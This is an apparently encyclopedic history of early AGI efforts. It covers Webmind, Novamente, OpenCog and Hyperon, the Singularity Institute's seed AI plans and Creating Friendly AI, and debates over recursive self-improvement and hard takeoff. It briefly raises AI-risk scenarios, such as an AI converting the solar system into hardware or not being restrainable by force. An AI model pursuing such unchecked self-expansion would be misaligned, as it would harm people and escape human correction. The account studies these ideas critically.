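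The company had working products, but they provide little evidence of whether Webmind could think. Rogers, a trade journalist who covered the company before its first release, reported on a test of five automated trading models. The company claimed that adding information from news texts raised their profits by 300 to more than 1,100 percent and their share of winning trades from 57 to about 84 percent. The company had already tuned the models, and results of this kind often do not hold up on new data. By June 2001 the predictor had an eleven-month record of paper trading, in which a program makes imaginary trades at live prices.

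The developers had found that they could predict markets without the full system, and they built the Market Predictor as a separate, simpler program. Their tool for sorting documents into categories likewise used fairly standard methods, along with some of Webmind's code. Goertzel said that this tool was 98 percent accurate, compared with 40 to 60 percent for its competitors, but he described no test behind the comparison. Version 0.5 was too slow to run inside most products, so it instead produced lists of related words and concepts that simpler programs could use to index documents.

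All this was useful engineering, and it had a few paying customers, including the American office of a large Swiss bank. But it was narrow AI, and although it was evidence that the staff could write good software for particular tasks, it didn't support their theory of mind.

### Three explanations for the failure

The immediate cause of the closure was lack of money. In the summer of 2000 the company had agreed on an investment with an overseas media company. After eight months of negotiation, and with technology shares collapsing, the media company withdrew. Webmind Inc. announced in a notice that bankruptcy was extremely likely, and said the media company had withdrawn while the two sides were arranging the transfer of the money. Siciliano's friends offered replacement funding, but much of it also fell through after a minor scandal about one of the investors. The staff in Brazil, who had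 heard little about the problem, learned by email that it was their last day.

In his April essay, Goertzel compared his team to engineers who had built the world's first rocket and had only the nosecone left to put on when the money ran out. He described Webmind as three-quarters finished. He wrote that Webmind Inc. would still be in business if the media company had not withdrawn, though he admitted that one payment would not have secured its future.

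He also listed mistakes that he and his colleagues had made. They had hired too many isolated people around the world instead of building small local teams. They had not asked for five years of funding, as chip design companies sometimes do, although he thought he could have got it in 1998. They had no product attractive enough to sell easily, had hired too few good marketers, and took too long to realise they should charge customers for help using the software. By June he was blunter. In *Cognitive Bioscience* (Goertzel, 2001), an appeal for investors in a new company, he wrote that Webmind Inc. had never had a credible business model. In 1999 it had moved from financial prediction to Internet software because, as he put it, the market valued Internet companies at "infinity times earnings". He also called the choice of a Java framework a bad mistake and accepted substantial responsibility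 for the technical failures.

A sceptic can accept everything on this list and still doubt that success was close. Goertzel wrote that the slowness had kept the team from testing all of Webmind's processes in realistic situations or in interesting combinations, even though his theory was that intelligence would come from the combination. The team's design covered, on paper, every topic in a psychology textbook, but nobody had seen the system learn as a baby does.

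The company's forecasts support the sceptic. Rogers reported that Webmind would be ready for commercial use by the end of January, and in April 1999 the company promised version 1.0 by the end of that year. In March 2001, Goertzel expected version 1.0 in one to three years, and the April notice gave a date of mid-2002. The earlier dates may have referred to a more modest commercial release, since by 2001 "version 1.0" meant a program that could hold intelligent conversations in English. Even so, after three years of work, the thinking machine was at least a year away.

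Later work also cast doubt on the claim that Webmind was three-quarters finished. By June three people had spent two months reimplementing the design in C with a completely different architecture, and Goertzel said that they now had more use for Webmind's designs than for most of its code. More money would have paid for more experiments, but it was unclear in 2001 whether they would have produced a mind. Goertzel conceded in *Digital Intuition* that only a working system would convince the sceptics.

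### Plans for self-modification

Goertzel intended Webmind to become a seed AI with version 2.0, due one to three years after version 1.0. Under the plan in his overview, the developers would teach the program to solve progressively harder problems in mathematics and programming. They would translate textbook knowledge about algorithms into Mizar, a formal language for mathematics, and then into nodes and links. To give the program a useful view of its own code, they would convert the Java into a graph of the states the program could pass through, using a method another company had developed to speed up Java programs.

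Unlike Eurisko, Webmind would learn programming before it edited its own code. Goertzel expected recursive self-improvement to follow, but he thought reaching superhuman intelligence would probably take years rather than hours, so he was not predicting a hard takeoff.

Goertzel was not entirely consistent about how hard programming would be for such a system. In the overview he suggested that it would in many ways be easier than weather or politics, which the system could not experience directly. In June he called source code a very poor first subject for a baby AI, because it consists mostly of processes and offers little data. Yudkowsky had called source code an AI's natural habitat. Goertzel now preferred molecular biology, which offered plenty of varied data and required little of the common sense that people get from having bodies.

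### Novamente and OpenCog

Biology also had customers, so the new company planned to sell software for analysing which genes are active in a cell and spend the profits on general intelligence. Goertzel asked for $100,000, enough to pay six Brazilian engineers for six months, and forecast that with another $1 million the company could have revenues of $20 million to $80 million in 2003. The venture grew into two small companies, Biomind for the biological work and Novamente for the thinking machine. *Novamente* is Portuguese for "again" and sounds like "new mind".

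Novamente kept Webmind's central idea in a simpler form. Its memory was a network of "atoms", which were nodes and links. Each atom carried a truth value, which recorded how probable something was and how much evidence there was for it, and an attention value, which recorded how important the atom was at the moment. The link from "bird" to "flies", for example, might have a high probability based on many observations, but low importance while the system was thinking about cars. The system spent its time on important atoms and removed those that stayed unimportant. Probabilistic logic and a method for evolving small programs both worked on this network. The system could also store procedures as atoms, so it might eventually learn better procedures for its own thinking, well before it could rewrite its source code.

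The paid work remained narrow. Biomind's researchers searched data from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention for combinations of genetic variants that could distinguish people with chronic fatigue syndrome from healthy people. Novamente also made virtual dogs that could learn tricks in online worlds. This was closer to the original plan for a baby that learns by interaction but, like the Biomind project, it did not require the whole design to work.

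In 2008 Goertzel and his colleagues released much of the code as an open-source project called OpenCog. It had support from the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, a nonprofit that Yudkowsky had co-founded in 2000 and where Goertzel was now director of research. The alliance was odd because Yudkowsky had written in 2005 that everyone would die if Novamente succeeded. Yudkowsky later explained that he considered Goertzel mostly harmless because he did not expect Goertzel to succeed.

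Open-source release removed one of the problems that had shut down Webmind Inc., since a project run largely by volunteers can't go bankrupt in the same way, but it did not bring a large, steady team. Mind Matters' *Are We on the Cusp of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI)?* (2020), an account of an interview with Goertzel, reported that he saw the main remaining obstacles as too little funding and computing infrastructure that did not suit AGI. He had named much the same obstacles in 2001.

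By then he was also running SingularityNET, a company that raised money by selling a digital currency. It became the main backer of a complete rewrite called OpenCog Hyperon. The developers wanted a system that was easier to program and could spread a very large network of atoms over many machines. They also created a new language, MeTTa, whose programs are made of atoms, so one program can inspect and rewrite another. An early version of Hyperon came out in 2024.

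As of 2026, Hyperon has produced mostly these tools and some small demonstrations, such as logical reasoning and agents in simple game worlds. Its developers have also connected it to language models, which supply the fluent English that Webmind was supposed to learn from its teachers. The tools make it much more practical to test Goertzel's theory that reasoning, evolutionary learning and the control of attention achieve more together than apart. But Hyperon has not yet shown the broad ability to learn that he expected from Webmind within a few years.

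## The Singularity Institute's plan to build a seed AI

Goertzel's team wanted to build a mind first and let it modify itself later, whereas Yudkowsky wanted to design for self-improvement from the beginning. He posted *The Plan to Singularity* to three mailing lists on 1 January 2000, before there was an organisation to carry it out. The plan covered technology, staff, publicity, fundraising and possible government interference. He meant to found a nonprofit institute that would build a smarter-than-human machine.

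### A deadline set by nanotechnology

Yudkowsky's target for superhuman AI was 2010, and preferably 2005. These dates were his estimate of how soon it had to exist to arrive before nanotechnology, not his forecast of when it most likely would. He thought nanotechnology, the ability to build machines atom by atom, was the technology most likely to wipe out humanity. Garfinkel (2022), in *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates*, quotes an essay Yudkowsky last revised in about 1999, in which he guessed that nanotechnology would arrive by 2010 and called its deliberate misuse a virtual certainty. If he was right, a careful project that finished in 2020 would be useless. But nanotechnology of this kind did not arrive by 2010, so the reason for hurrying was mistaken.

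Yudkowsky thought a mind was too complex for any single project with a realistic budget to build. He therefore wanted volunteers to write the core of the system, called Aicore, as an open-source project like the Linux operating system. Companies would build products on it, starting with tools to help programmers find bugs. Information technology made up half of capital spending in the United States, he wrote, so cheaper programming would be profitable enough to create an AI industry. The companies' improvements would go back into the shared system, and a final project would turn it into a seed AI.

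Yudkowsky expected to run this "Last Program" on rented supercomputers. Earlier, in October 1999, *The next 100 months* (Yudkowsky, 1999) described a hoped-for timeline in which the institute would announce in July 2007 that it was testing an AI, and ask people to donate the world's spare computing power for one day the following January. In the later plan, he dropped the idea of running the program across the Internet because it might attract regulation or protest. He also considered moving the open-source project to Australia or China if American laws got in the way.

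The institute would start with one or two full-time developers and grow to a couple of dozen people once it had a major sponsor. Yudkowsky hoped for foundation grants at first and money from Silicon Valley millionaires later.

### From an industry to a private team

Yudkowsky founded the Singularity Institute in Atlanta in July 2000 with Sabine Atkins and Brian Atkins, an Internet entrepreneur he had met on the Extropians list. By September he had declared much of the plan obsolete. He explained in a note added to it that a private research team would now design the seed AI in three stages, without open-source development and perhaps without an AI industry.

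The note attributed the change to a better understanding of seed AI, which might make it possible to build one with fewer resources. Yudkowsky had set out his new ideas in a long design document, *Coding a Transhuman AI 2*. He kept the original plan as a fallback in case the problem proved harder than he expected. The new plan needed far fewer resources, but it was supported only by theory, since nobody had written a program showing that a small team could do what he had recently considered too much for any single project.

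Fehlinger (2001), in *What's in store for 2008?*, quoted Yudkowsky as saying that his date for the Singularity had also moved, from 2025 to 2008, and asked why. Yudkowsky replied that it was mainly because he had worked out how to build the AI himself on a Beowulf network, a cluster of ordinary computers. He had also cut his estimate of the computing power needed by three or four orders of magnitude. Neurons fire at most about 200 times a second, and he argued that the brain needs so many of them largely to make up for their slowness. A spreadsheet would also need massively parallel hardware if it ran on a 200-hertz processor. His earlier figure for human-equivalent computing was 10<sup>17</sup> operations a second, so the new one was between 10<sup>13</sup> and 10<sup>14</sup>.

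He gave two further reasons. Nanotechnology had advanced much faster than he expected, and he had started to ask when he needed to act to do something before the Singularity. Neither is good evidence that a seed AI would work by 2008, since the first is mostly a reason to want one sooner and the second is about his own planning.

Samantha Atkins, another subscriber, asked where she could find the write-up, the development plan, and the plan for funding and staff. Yudkowsky answered that he had said he thought he knew how to do it, not that he had written it down. The institute first had to obtain tax-exempt status, and then he had to make the design detailed enough for engineers to start on. After that, the institute would raise money and find and hire "highly intelligent engineers". In April 2001, Yudkowsky (2001) announced that the institute had its tax exemption. He said its long-term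 purpose was to "directly implement the Singularity" by designing, developing and teaching a seed AI.

Garfinkel quotes a 2001 forecast by Yudkowsky that the institute's final-stage AI would "reach transhumanity sometime between 2005 and 2020, probably around 2008 or 2010". Unlike the deadline in the original plan, this was a prediction about his own project, though the years were almost the same. Elsewhere in 2001 he wrote that he had a target date, not a projection, and that with $100 million a year he would have a reasonable chance of reaching the Singularity by 2005. No donor offered him anything close to that, so the claim about 2005 was never tested. The forecast for 2005 to 2020, which did not depend on such a sum, turned out to be wrong.

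### Flare and the first milestones

The institute's most concrete technical project was Flare, a programming language meant for writing a seed AI. The project launched on 23 July 2001 under Dmitriy Myshkin. An encyclopedia article, *Singularity Institute* (2011), lists eight languages that inspired Flare's features, including Python, Java and Lisp. According to the introduction to Flare's documentation, quoted by Garfinkel, the language would solve problems that "cannot realistically be solved in any other language". The institute cancelled Flare in 2003. According to the encyclopedia article, the work lapsed as the institute gave more attention to making AI safe.

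Two weeks after the launch, *Milestones for GISAI* (Yudkowsky, 2001), a message to the SL4 list, described what the language was for. GISAI stood for *General Intelligence and Seed AI*, the latest account of Yudkowsky's design. The first milestone was to get the parts of the program working separately, and the second was to get them working together to produce one "choreographed" thought. The programmers would choose the thought in advance, build general machinery that could produce it, and debug the machinery until it did. They were not allowed to write special code for that thought.

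The next steps were about concepts, which Yudkowsky called symbols. Programmers would write a symbol for "three billiard balls" by hand, so that the AI could recognise three balls, recall an example and use the idea in a thought. They would work up to "three sets of four billiard balls" and then write a symbol for "number". After that they would delete the symbol for three billiard balls and see whether the AI could form it again, at first with the steps arranged for it, and later by itself in a simulated world where the idea was useful. Lenat's AM had found numbers by altering short pieces of Lisp that described lists. Yudkowsky wanted an AI to find them from what it perceived, and he expected the general idea of number to be extremely difficult to form.

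He guessed that the AI might learn tic-tac-toe once it could string thoughts together by filling in blanks in ready-made patterns. This was a modest but useful test, because anyone could have seen whether the program passed. Throughout this period, simple heuristics would improve other heuristics in the background, as in Eurisko.

That was the first of three stages. In the second, the AI would use its general intelligence to understand its own design and rewrite itself from Flare into machine code. In the third, the programmers would mostly teach it, or give it more hardware, until its skills reached human level and the Singularity followed. Yudkowsky used "hard takeoff" to mean self-improvement that needs little further help from people and continues until the AI is well beyond human intelligence. He thought this would probably begin before the AI was fully equal to humans, and he could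 not rule out an even earlier start. He wrote that he knew how to do many things he thought sufficient for a takeoff, but not which of them were necessary. The safety features therefore had to be in place well before anyone expected to need them.

In August 2001 he had called Flare necessary but far from sufficient for a seed AI. Its cancellation two years later suggests that either he had changed his mind about the tools or work on the AI itself was no longer close. There is no sign that the institute reached even the first milestone. Webmind Inc., which had 130 staff, had only just got all the parts of its program running together when it closed.

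In February 2002, Yudkowsky guessed that 80 percent of the effort of building a seed AI would go into general intelligence, 10 percent into making it self-improving and 10 percent into making it friendly. By this estimate, the program could begin to help a small team only after the team had worked out most of what the rest of the field had failed to solve.

### *Creating Friendly AI*

The last 10 percent soon took up most of Yudkowsky's time. His nearly book-length *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (2001) defined Friendly AI as the production of actions that benefit humans and do not harm them, in systems advanced enough to make real-world plans. Goertzel, then at Webmind, called the work the most intelligent writing about AI he had read in many years.

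Yudkowsky ruled out any method that relied on keeping the AI ignorant or limited, since such a method would fail once the AI improved itself. He also thought it prudent to assume that people could not restrain an AI by force. The AI would have to want to behave well, and keep wanting to as it rewrote itself.

Yudkowsky did not want programmers to list the right action for every situation. If people on some planet fought bitterly over which side of the road to drive on, but both parties really wanted fewer accidents, a friendly traffic controller would find out which side was safer and send the cars there. He extended this to morality in general. An ideal Friendly AI would do the right thing even if all its programmers had misunderstood what that was, because it would understand what they had been trying to achieve and could correct its own philosophy.

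Yudkowsky considered the objection that an AI asked to solve the Riemann hypothesis, an unsolved mathematical problem, might turn the whole solar system into computing hardware and kill everyone. He replied that the example horrifies people because they already know this would be unfriendly. An AI that fully understood the knowledge behind their judgement might not need any crude safeguards. But its designers would also have to make it care about people's objections, because a machine could predict them and still carry on. For this reason, much of the document concerned goal systems, but the institute had no AI on which to test them.

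### Money and programmers

The institute was very small for most of the decade. In *SIAI* (2011), Reinhart reviewed its tax filings for 2002 to 2009 while deciding whether to donate. In the first years, its AI research spending was largely grants to Yudkowsky, which continued until it put him on a salary in 2006. It had about $32,000 at the end of 2004. In May of that year, its newsletter, *The SIAI Voice* (2004), had appealed for money to pay him a "subsistence salary" and thanked the appeal's first major donor for pledging $2,000.

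The institute received more money after it hired Tyler Emerson as executive director in 2004 and moved to the San Francisco Bay Area in February 2005. Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute* records a fundraising drive from December 2005 to February 2006, in which the investor Peter Thiel, a co-founder of PayPal, matched donations up to $100,000. According to the filings, the institute's balance was about $95,000 at the start of 2006. Donations grew markedly that year. Yudkowsky had correctly predicted that a few rich donors would provide most of the money, and in 2007 three people gave a total of $323,000: $125,000 from Thiel, $123,000 from Robert Zahra and $75,000 from Brian Cartmell.

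The institute took in more than it spent every year from 2002 to 2007. It ran a deficit in 2008, which Reinhart thought came from spending the previous year's surplus. These results show careful management, but a balance of $32,000 could not have paid a programming team for long. Lack of money is therefore a good explanation for the slow start but a weaker one for what happened later. The three large gifts of 2007 came to about ten times the balance at the end of 2004, and the institute still did not begin writing a seed AI. By then it was spending money on other things, including about $102,000 on the 2007 Singularity Summit, a public conference on advanced AI.

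Programmers were just as hard to recruit. In April 2003 Yudkowsky told the SL4 list that the institute needed bright programmers and an executive director, and that he was planning a book on rationality to attract talented people. Garfinkel quotes a later call for seed AI programmers, from 2005 or earlier, in which Yudkowsky wrote that a project with a deeper theory would need fewer people, but they would have to be brilliant. He knew people who had understood his published theory the first time but, in his opinion, lacked the ability to work on the project. He had no working program on which applicants could show that he had misjudged them. The institute was unlikely to find a team because its standard was so high and it could offer so little pay.

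### From building to safety

Even a full team would have had to wait, because Yudkowsky had changed his mind about the danger. In late 1999 he was not worried that a seed AI might turn on humanity. Timelines Wiki dates the change to between 2000 and 2003, when he came to see that a superintelligence would not necessarily follow human morality. In December 2004 he referred to his earlier mistake about the "inevitable benevolence" of superintelligences.

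This undid much of the case for speed. Building a sufficiently intelligent machine as soon as possible was the best way to protect humanity from nanotechnology if any such machine would be kind, but if its kindness depended on a design nobody had worked out, finishing first could itself cause a catastrophe. *Creating Friendly AI* had tried to address this by developing safety alongside the AI. The 2004 newsletter went further and said that the theory of Friendly AI must be "sufficiently complete" before the AI project could responsibly begin. The project still had not started in the institute's fourth year, and it now had to wait for a theory with no completion date.

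The institute's official statements changed more slowly. From 2000 to 2006, it stated in its tax filings that its purpose was to "Create a Friendly, self-improving Artificial Intelligence". In 2007 it changed this to developing safe, stable and self-modifying artificial general intelligence, which still sounds like a plan to build something. But its advertisement for that year's summit, *The Singularity Summit 2007* (2007), described it as an organisation for "the study of safe advanced AI". The code it supported in 2008 was Goertzel's OpenCog, not a design by Yudkowsky. By 2010 its stated mission was to develop the theory and particulars of safe self-improving AI and to help create a research community.

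The Singularity Institute never completely gave up the aim of building an AI. The mission it adopted in 2013, the year it became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), included doing research, raising awareness, giving advice and, "as necessary", implementing a smarter-than-human intelligence. MIRI's *Form 990* (2025), its tax filing for 2024, gives the general aim of ensuring that the creation of such an intelligence has a positive impact. MIRI spent $6.51 million in 2024, according to ProPublica's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute Inc*.

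### The early forecasts in hindsight

Yudkowsky knew that predicting early dates risked embarrassment. In October 2001 Eugene Leitl joked on the Extropians list that anyone who predicts the Singularity for 2040 or 2050 can avoid looking foolish by retiring to an old people's home first. Yudkowsky agreed that this mattered, because some people can't bear the thought of looking foolish. His willingness to name years made his forecasts easy to check. By April 2004 the institute's introductory text was vaguer. *The Singularity Institute* (2004), a blog post from that month, quoted its forecast of smarter-than-human intelligence within "the next few years or decades".

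Yudkowsky later disowned his early work. He wrote that readers should treat anything from 2001 or earlier as the work of "a different person who also happens to be named 'Eliezer Yudkowsky'", whose opinions he did not share. Garfinkel thought this didn't adequately account for the forecasts. In his reading, Yudkowsky's essays about his youthful mistakes deal mainly with his failure to see how hard and important it was to make an AI safe, and don't explain why he had been so confident that a small team could build one within a few years, or that nanotechnology was about to arrive. Garfinkel says he chose his examples because they were bad predictions, so they can't establish how good a forecaster Yudkowsky was overall. But Garfinkel did identify a gap. Yudkowsky had given up the plan because he decided it was dangerous, which left open whether it could have worked.

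## The argument for seed AI and the first objections

Yudkowsky made his fullest case that a seed AI could work in the third part of *Levels of Organization in General Intelligence* (Yudkowsky, 2002), a paper he wrote while the Singularity Institute was still looking for money to build a seed AI. Goertzel and Pennachin included the paper in their 2007 book *Artificial General Intelligence*, for which they had sought contributors who disagreed with them.

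The argument began in 1998 as an answer to Max More, a philosopher and a leading figure among the Extropians. More was sure that people would achieve human-level AI but doubted that drastically superhuman AI would follow immediately. In *Singularity Analysis*, Yudkowsky (1998) called this the best objection raised in a colloquium on Vinge's Singularity and allowed that More could be right. Yudkowsky started to list the properties of a self-improving program that would settle the question, then realised that the list needed its own page, which became *Coding a Transhuman AI*. He announced its second version in a mailing-list message, *SITE* (Yudkowsky, 2000), with the words "The theory of general intelligence has arrived." *General Intelligence and Seed AI* followed in 2001, and the paper for Goertzel and Pennachin in 2002.

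### An intelligent core

Yudkowsky divided the mind into five levels, each built on the one below. The lowest is code, which corresponds to neurons in a brain. The second is the sensory modalities, such as sight, which pick out features like edges and textures. Concepts are reusable patterns that a mind abstracts from experience, and thoughts combine concepts into temporary mental images. Someone who hears the phrase "triangular light bulb" for the first time imposes one concept on another and may picture a glass pyramid with rounded edges. The highest level, deliberation, consists of sequences of thoughts that explain, plan or design something. Yudkowsky blamed many of AI's failures on programmers who tried to write the upper levels directly, for example by storing "light bulb" as a bare label with links to other labels.

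A seed AI would need all five levels in some form before it could do much for itself, and in the third part of the paper Yudkowsky assumed that its programmers had had some success in building them. He called recursive self-improvement "a consequence of seed AI, not a cheap way to achieve AI". An AI of low intelligence can understand only small pieces of a complicated system such as its own code. So at first the programmers would have to give it small components to work on, with a clear measure of success for each, such as how quickly a search of its memory returns something useful.

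Some later accounts of the idea omit this condition. LessWrong's *Seed AI*, an encyclopedia entry on a forum that Yudkowsky founded, describes a program that would probably start with minimal intelligence and reach human level by rewriting itself many times without human intervention. In the 2002 paper, by contrast, people do nearly all the early work.

Yudkowsky still expected an advantage from self-improvement, because evolution had been limited in the changes it could make. Natural selection keeps a change only if it helps immediately, so it almost never makes two changes that are useful together but harmful apart. The genetic code, for example, has 64 three-letter "words" for only 20 amino acids and a stop signal. Giving one of the spare words a new meaning would wreck almost everything built on the code, unless millions of other changes happened at the same time. Programmers make coordinated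 changes every day, and an AI that could do the same might reorganise itself in ways that evolution never reorganised the brain.

### Weak and strong self-improvement

Yudkowsky separated every process of improvement into an improver and the material it works on. In a weakly self-improving process, each gain in the material makes the next gain easier, but the improver stays the same. Human culture works this way. Someone who knows algebra can learn calculus, and printing makes every science easier to learn, but the brains that do the learning have hardly changed in fifty thousand years. The evolution of human ancestors was also weakly self-improving. Each adaptation for language or intelligence made others more useful, but natural selection worked as it always had.

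In a strongly self-improving process, improving the material also improves the improver. If a seed AI rewrites its procedure for forming concepts, it may form better concepts about programming, which may let it notice a fault in the new procedure that it could not have noticed before. Yudkowsky concluded that the history of culture sets neither an upper nor a lower limit on how fast such a process could go. It could be slower than culture because culture has always drawn on full human intelligence, whereas a seed AI starts with a very weak improver and may at first make almost no progress by itself.

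Some critics said that self-improving intelligence was circular and therefore impossible. Yudkowsky replied that they were treating intelligence as a single opaque thing. A mind's subsystems are computational processes, and an AI could speed up its own memory search the same way it would speed up anyone else's. This refutes the logical objection but doesn't show how much the AI would gain.

Eric Baum, who wrote *What Is Thought?*, raised a better objection with Yudkowsky in July 2006. He saw no real difference between weak and strong self-improvement. The top level of an intelligent system might be simple, fixed code, such as an auctioneer that accepts the highest bid from competing modules, and all the improvement could take place in the modules. He also thought culture had changed human thinking itself, because people who learn discoveries such as recursion and the axiomatic method can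 think in ways they could not before.

Yudkowsky answered that people cannot speed up their neurons from 200 cycles a second to 200 million by thinking. Education and culture change only the upper levels of the mind, and he expected the largest gains from changes to the lower levels. Advice to try to falsify your theories does nothing for a rock it is carved on, but it can help a person, who already has a brain capable of following it.

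Baum had shown that the line between weak and strong self-improvement is less sharp than the paper suggests, since some ideas do improve the improver. Yudkowsky had good reason to think that access to the lower levels would matter, but his clearest example was hardware, and he admitted that the gains from better low-level software were harder to explain. He also softened the paper's statement that a seed AI is a strongly self-improving process, now saying only that it should be possible to construct some minds that are strongly self-improving.

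### The stages of development

Yudkowsky described the path to self-improvement on three scales, each with four stages. He started with the optimising compiler, an ordinary tool that translates a program into faster machine instructions without changing what the program does.

| Stage | Understanding of code | Self-improvement | Share of the work |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The AI can rewrite code but not change the method the code carries out. | It applies fixed routines until they find nothing more to change. | It adds nothing to what a compiler can do. |
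| 2 | It knows simple facts about what code is for, and can change the method accordingly. | It searches for improvements, but equal gains cost exponentially more computing. | It improves a few components, and programmers do nearly everything else. |
| 3 | It can trace a measure of usefulness to particular code, and invent and test new methods. | It always has more improvements in view, but only programmers can open up new kinds. | It does a significant part of the work, but nearly all the creative ideas come from programmers. |
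| 4 | It can invent a new mental process and fit it into the whole mind. | Its own changes sometimes make it clever enough to see new kinds of improvement. | It does the same kind of work as the programmers, who are better at it or have more time. |

An AI could be at different stages on different scales. For example, it might do much of the routine programming while people still came up with all the new kinds of improvement. Eurisko probably belongs at the second stage of self-improvement, because it searched extensively for new heuristics but found few valuable ones.

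At the second stage of understanding, an AI would see what two versions of the same data structure have in common despite their different code. Yudkowsky wrote in 2002 that no AI could work this out by itself, but language models now do it routinely.

He left the next stages off his lists because AI researchers generally considered them taboo, but he still described them. The AI would first do as much of the work as its programmers, then more. Finally, it would reach open-ended self-improvement, when the changes it can find at one level of intelligence are enough to raise it to the next, where it can find more.

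### Advantages over human programmers

Yudkowsky thought that an AI might outdo people at programming before it equalled them in general intelligence. He compared a human programmer to a blind painter with no visual cortex, who has to paint a picture one pixel at a time. An AI could instead have a "codic cortex", a sense for code. In *What is a codic cortex?* (Yudkowsky, 2000), he said he intended the analogy with vision to be exact. The visual cortex finds the edge of a knife but doesn't decide what to do with the knife. Similarly, a codic cortex would notice small features of a program, then the larger features they make up, but it would not turn goals into designs.

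An AI would also have greater serial speed, the rate at which it can take one step after another. Chips in 2002 could perform billions of steps a second, while a neuron could perform about 200. A computer would have to use much of this speed to imitate the brain's billions of neurons working in parallel, but Yudkowsky thought that an AI's simple, routine thinking might run orders of magnitude faster than its more demanding thought. With enough hardware, even its full intelligence might run substantially faster than human deliberation. Since an AI need not get bored, it could also give all its code the close attention that people reserve for a few critical lines.

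The third advantage was added hardware. Over about five million years, the front part of the human brain grew to roughly six times the size expected for a comparable primate, while computing power that doubles every eighteen months grows sixfold in 3.9 years. Yudkowsky added that a project with an important result might raise enough money to buy hundreds of times as much computing power at once. He acknowledged that intelligence depends more on software than on hardware, and that the brain still had far more raw power than any supercomputer. But people can only pool their brainpower by working in groups, and he thought a single larger mind would be much more useful because one human has a tremendous advantage over six chimpanzees, compared with the fair advantage six humans have over one.

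Foresight Institute's *Singularity and the codic cortex*, a blog post from a nonprofit best known for its interest in nanotechnology, disputes the first advantage and part of the second. It argues that people already become better programmers by learning ideas and making tools. The post's author had punched his first 10,000 lines of code onto cards, and could now do in a few lines what had once taken a whole box of cards. He had seen no argument that changing the lower levels of a mind would work better. He also thought that any intelligent mind would get bored, because boredom leads people to build machines for repetitive jobs. His example was a joke about a programmer who wrote thousands of lines a day until he learned about loops.

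The post's main objection is that a special sense would help only with the bookkeeping. The hard part of programming is understanding the program's subject and inventing new concepts for dealing with it, which takes general intelligence. Research on "automatic programming", which aimed to turn a customer's written English specification into a working program, disappeared in the 1980s. One veteran of the field blamed the difficulty of understanding the English, which nobody could do without solving the whole problem of AI.

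Later experience favours each side on a different point. Language models became good at programming while still poor at many things that people find easy, which supports Yudkowsky's view that code would suit a machine. But they learned to program from text, along with a great deal of general knowledge, without needing a separate codic cortex.

### Why an AI might not stop at human level

More's doubt was about what would happen after an AI reached human level. In 1998 Yudkowsky had made a strong case that AIs would stop there. Nearly all humans have about the same intelligence, so human level is a reasonable guess for where AIs will get stuck. He answered that genes, not human intelligence, direct the wiring of the brain, and that they do so through a much simpler process. The level at which the brain stopped is therefore little evidence of where a mind that redesigned itself would stop.

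By 2002 Yudkowsky had a more general argument. Humans are the first species on their branch of evolution that can study intelligence, so they should expect to be just above the minimum needed for science, even if much higher levels are possible. An AI would have different hardware from a brain and a different kind of designer, so it would be a remarkable coincidence if every way of improving it stopped working at the human level. Its abilities would also be uneven. An AI that could do everything a person can, and also calculate like a computer, would already be more than human. He had earlier imagined Kasparov wondering where to put his queen and examining a million moves in the blink of an eye.

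The argument from coincidence is a good one against a permanent halt at exactly human level. It is weaker against a long delay near that level, because human designers could cause one, and then it would be no coincidence that the AI had stopped there. Yudkowsky himself had described an AI in *Singularity Analysis* that becomes no more efficient than its makers could have made it, and stays at human level through two or three doublings of computing power. He guessed that this delay could last ten years at most.

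### How many dominoes fall

Yudkowsky compared self-improvement to a row of dominoes. The effect of pushing one depends less on its size than on whether it knocks over the next. A simple model, which is not in his paper, makes this exact. Suppose that each improvement allows the AI to make, on average, *k* more improvements of the same size. One improvement by the programmers then leads to *k* more, those lead to *k*², and so on. If *k* is less than 1, the total is

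1 + *k* + *k*² + *k*³ + … = 1/(1 − *k*).

When *k* is 0.5, the total is 2, so the AI doubles the value of its programmers' work. When *k* is 0.9, the total is 10, and at 0.99 it is 100. When *k* is 1 or more, the total has no limit. A small change in *k* therefore matters much more near 1 than at the low end. In 1998 Yudkowsky had called this threshold the Transcend Point, where each gain in intelligence makes the AI efficient enough to produce another gain at least as large. He guessed that an AI would reach it when it came to understand its own architecture, and would probably be stuck for some time before that.

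Even a value of *k* above 1 would not by itself produce a hard takeoff, because the model measures growth per round of improvement, not per day. At *k* = 1, ten rounds turn one improvement into eleven. If each round takes a month, that is ten more improvements in ten months, which an ordinary software company might manage. At *k* = 2, the same ten rounds bring the total to 2,047 but still take ten months.

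To measure *k*, researchers would need a program that can improve itself. They would let it make one round of changes, then give the new version the same computing time to make another, without human help. They would then compare the gains from each round on problems that none of the versions had worked on. If the gains stayed the same size over many rounds, *k* would be about 1.

Yudkowsky's paper contains no such measurement. He had no program to measure, and Lenat had not published the figures that might have allowed an estimate for Eurisko. Yudkowsky wrote that "we have no idea" where open-ended self-improvement begins, or how fast progress would be afterwards. He had given reasons why *k* might exceed 1 in a mind with access to its own code, but he had not shown that it would.

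### The bootstrap fallacy

Many AI researchers thought experience had shown that a machine able to improve itself without limit is an illusion, which they called the bootstrap fallacy. In *Self-improving AI* (2007), the computer scientist J. Storrs Hall assessed the arguments on both sides. According to Hall, the researchers' view rested on half a century of programs that had stopped improving at a disappointingly low level. Programs that learned from experience could not learn outside a predefined area, and more general programs "learned" only when somebody programmed them. People cited AM and Eurisko most often as examples, which Hall found ironic because these two programs had come closest to succeeding.

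Hall agreed that the rule was true of many programs, but asked whether it had to be true of all possible ones. There might be a threshold, which he called universality, above which a learner can keep improving indefinitely. Sceptics could point out that no known animal has crossed it. Chimpanzees learn a great deal, but they will never build an AI as clever as a chimpanzee, and no individual human becomes more intelligent ever faster.

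The sceptics also had a more theoretical argument, based on inductive bias, the preference for some explanations over others that a learner needs in order to generalise from examples. A strong preference lets it learn quickly in areas where the preference is right but makes it miss the correct explanation elsewhere. They concluded that any learner fast enough to be useful would work well only in a limited range of areas.

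Hall countered with examples of processes that should have stalled by the same reasoning but didn't. Evolution, like AM, searches for useful structures and then searches among combinations of them. If such a search always stalled, life would never have got past single cells. Living cells also copy themselves, even though the fact that no factory can do so might suggest that self-reproduction is impossible.

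Hall found the example of the scientific community the most convincing. Individual scientists become set in their ways and eventually die, but science as a whole keeps replacing one framework with another and has no apparent upper limit. Because scientists have different biases, somebody eventually has one that suits the problem. Hall argued that if engineers can build a machine with human-level intelligence, they can build a community of such machines that does what science does, and he concluded that universality is possible.

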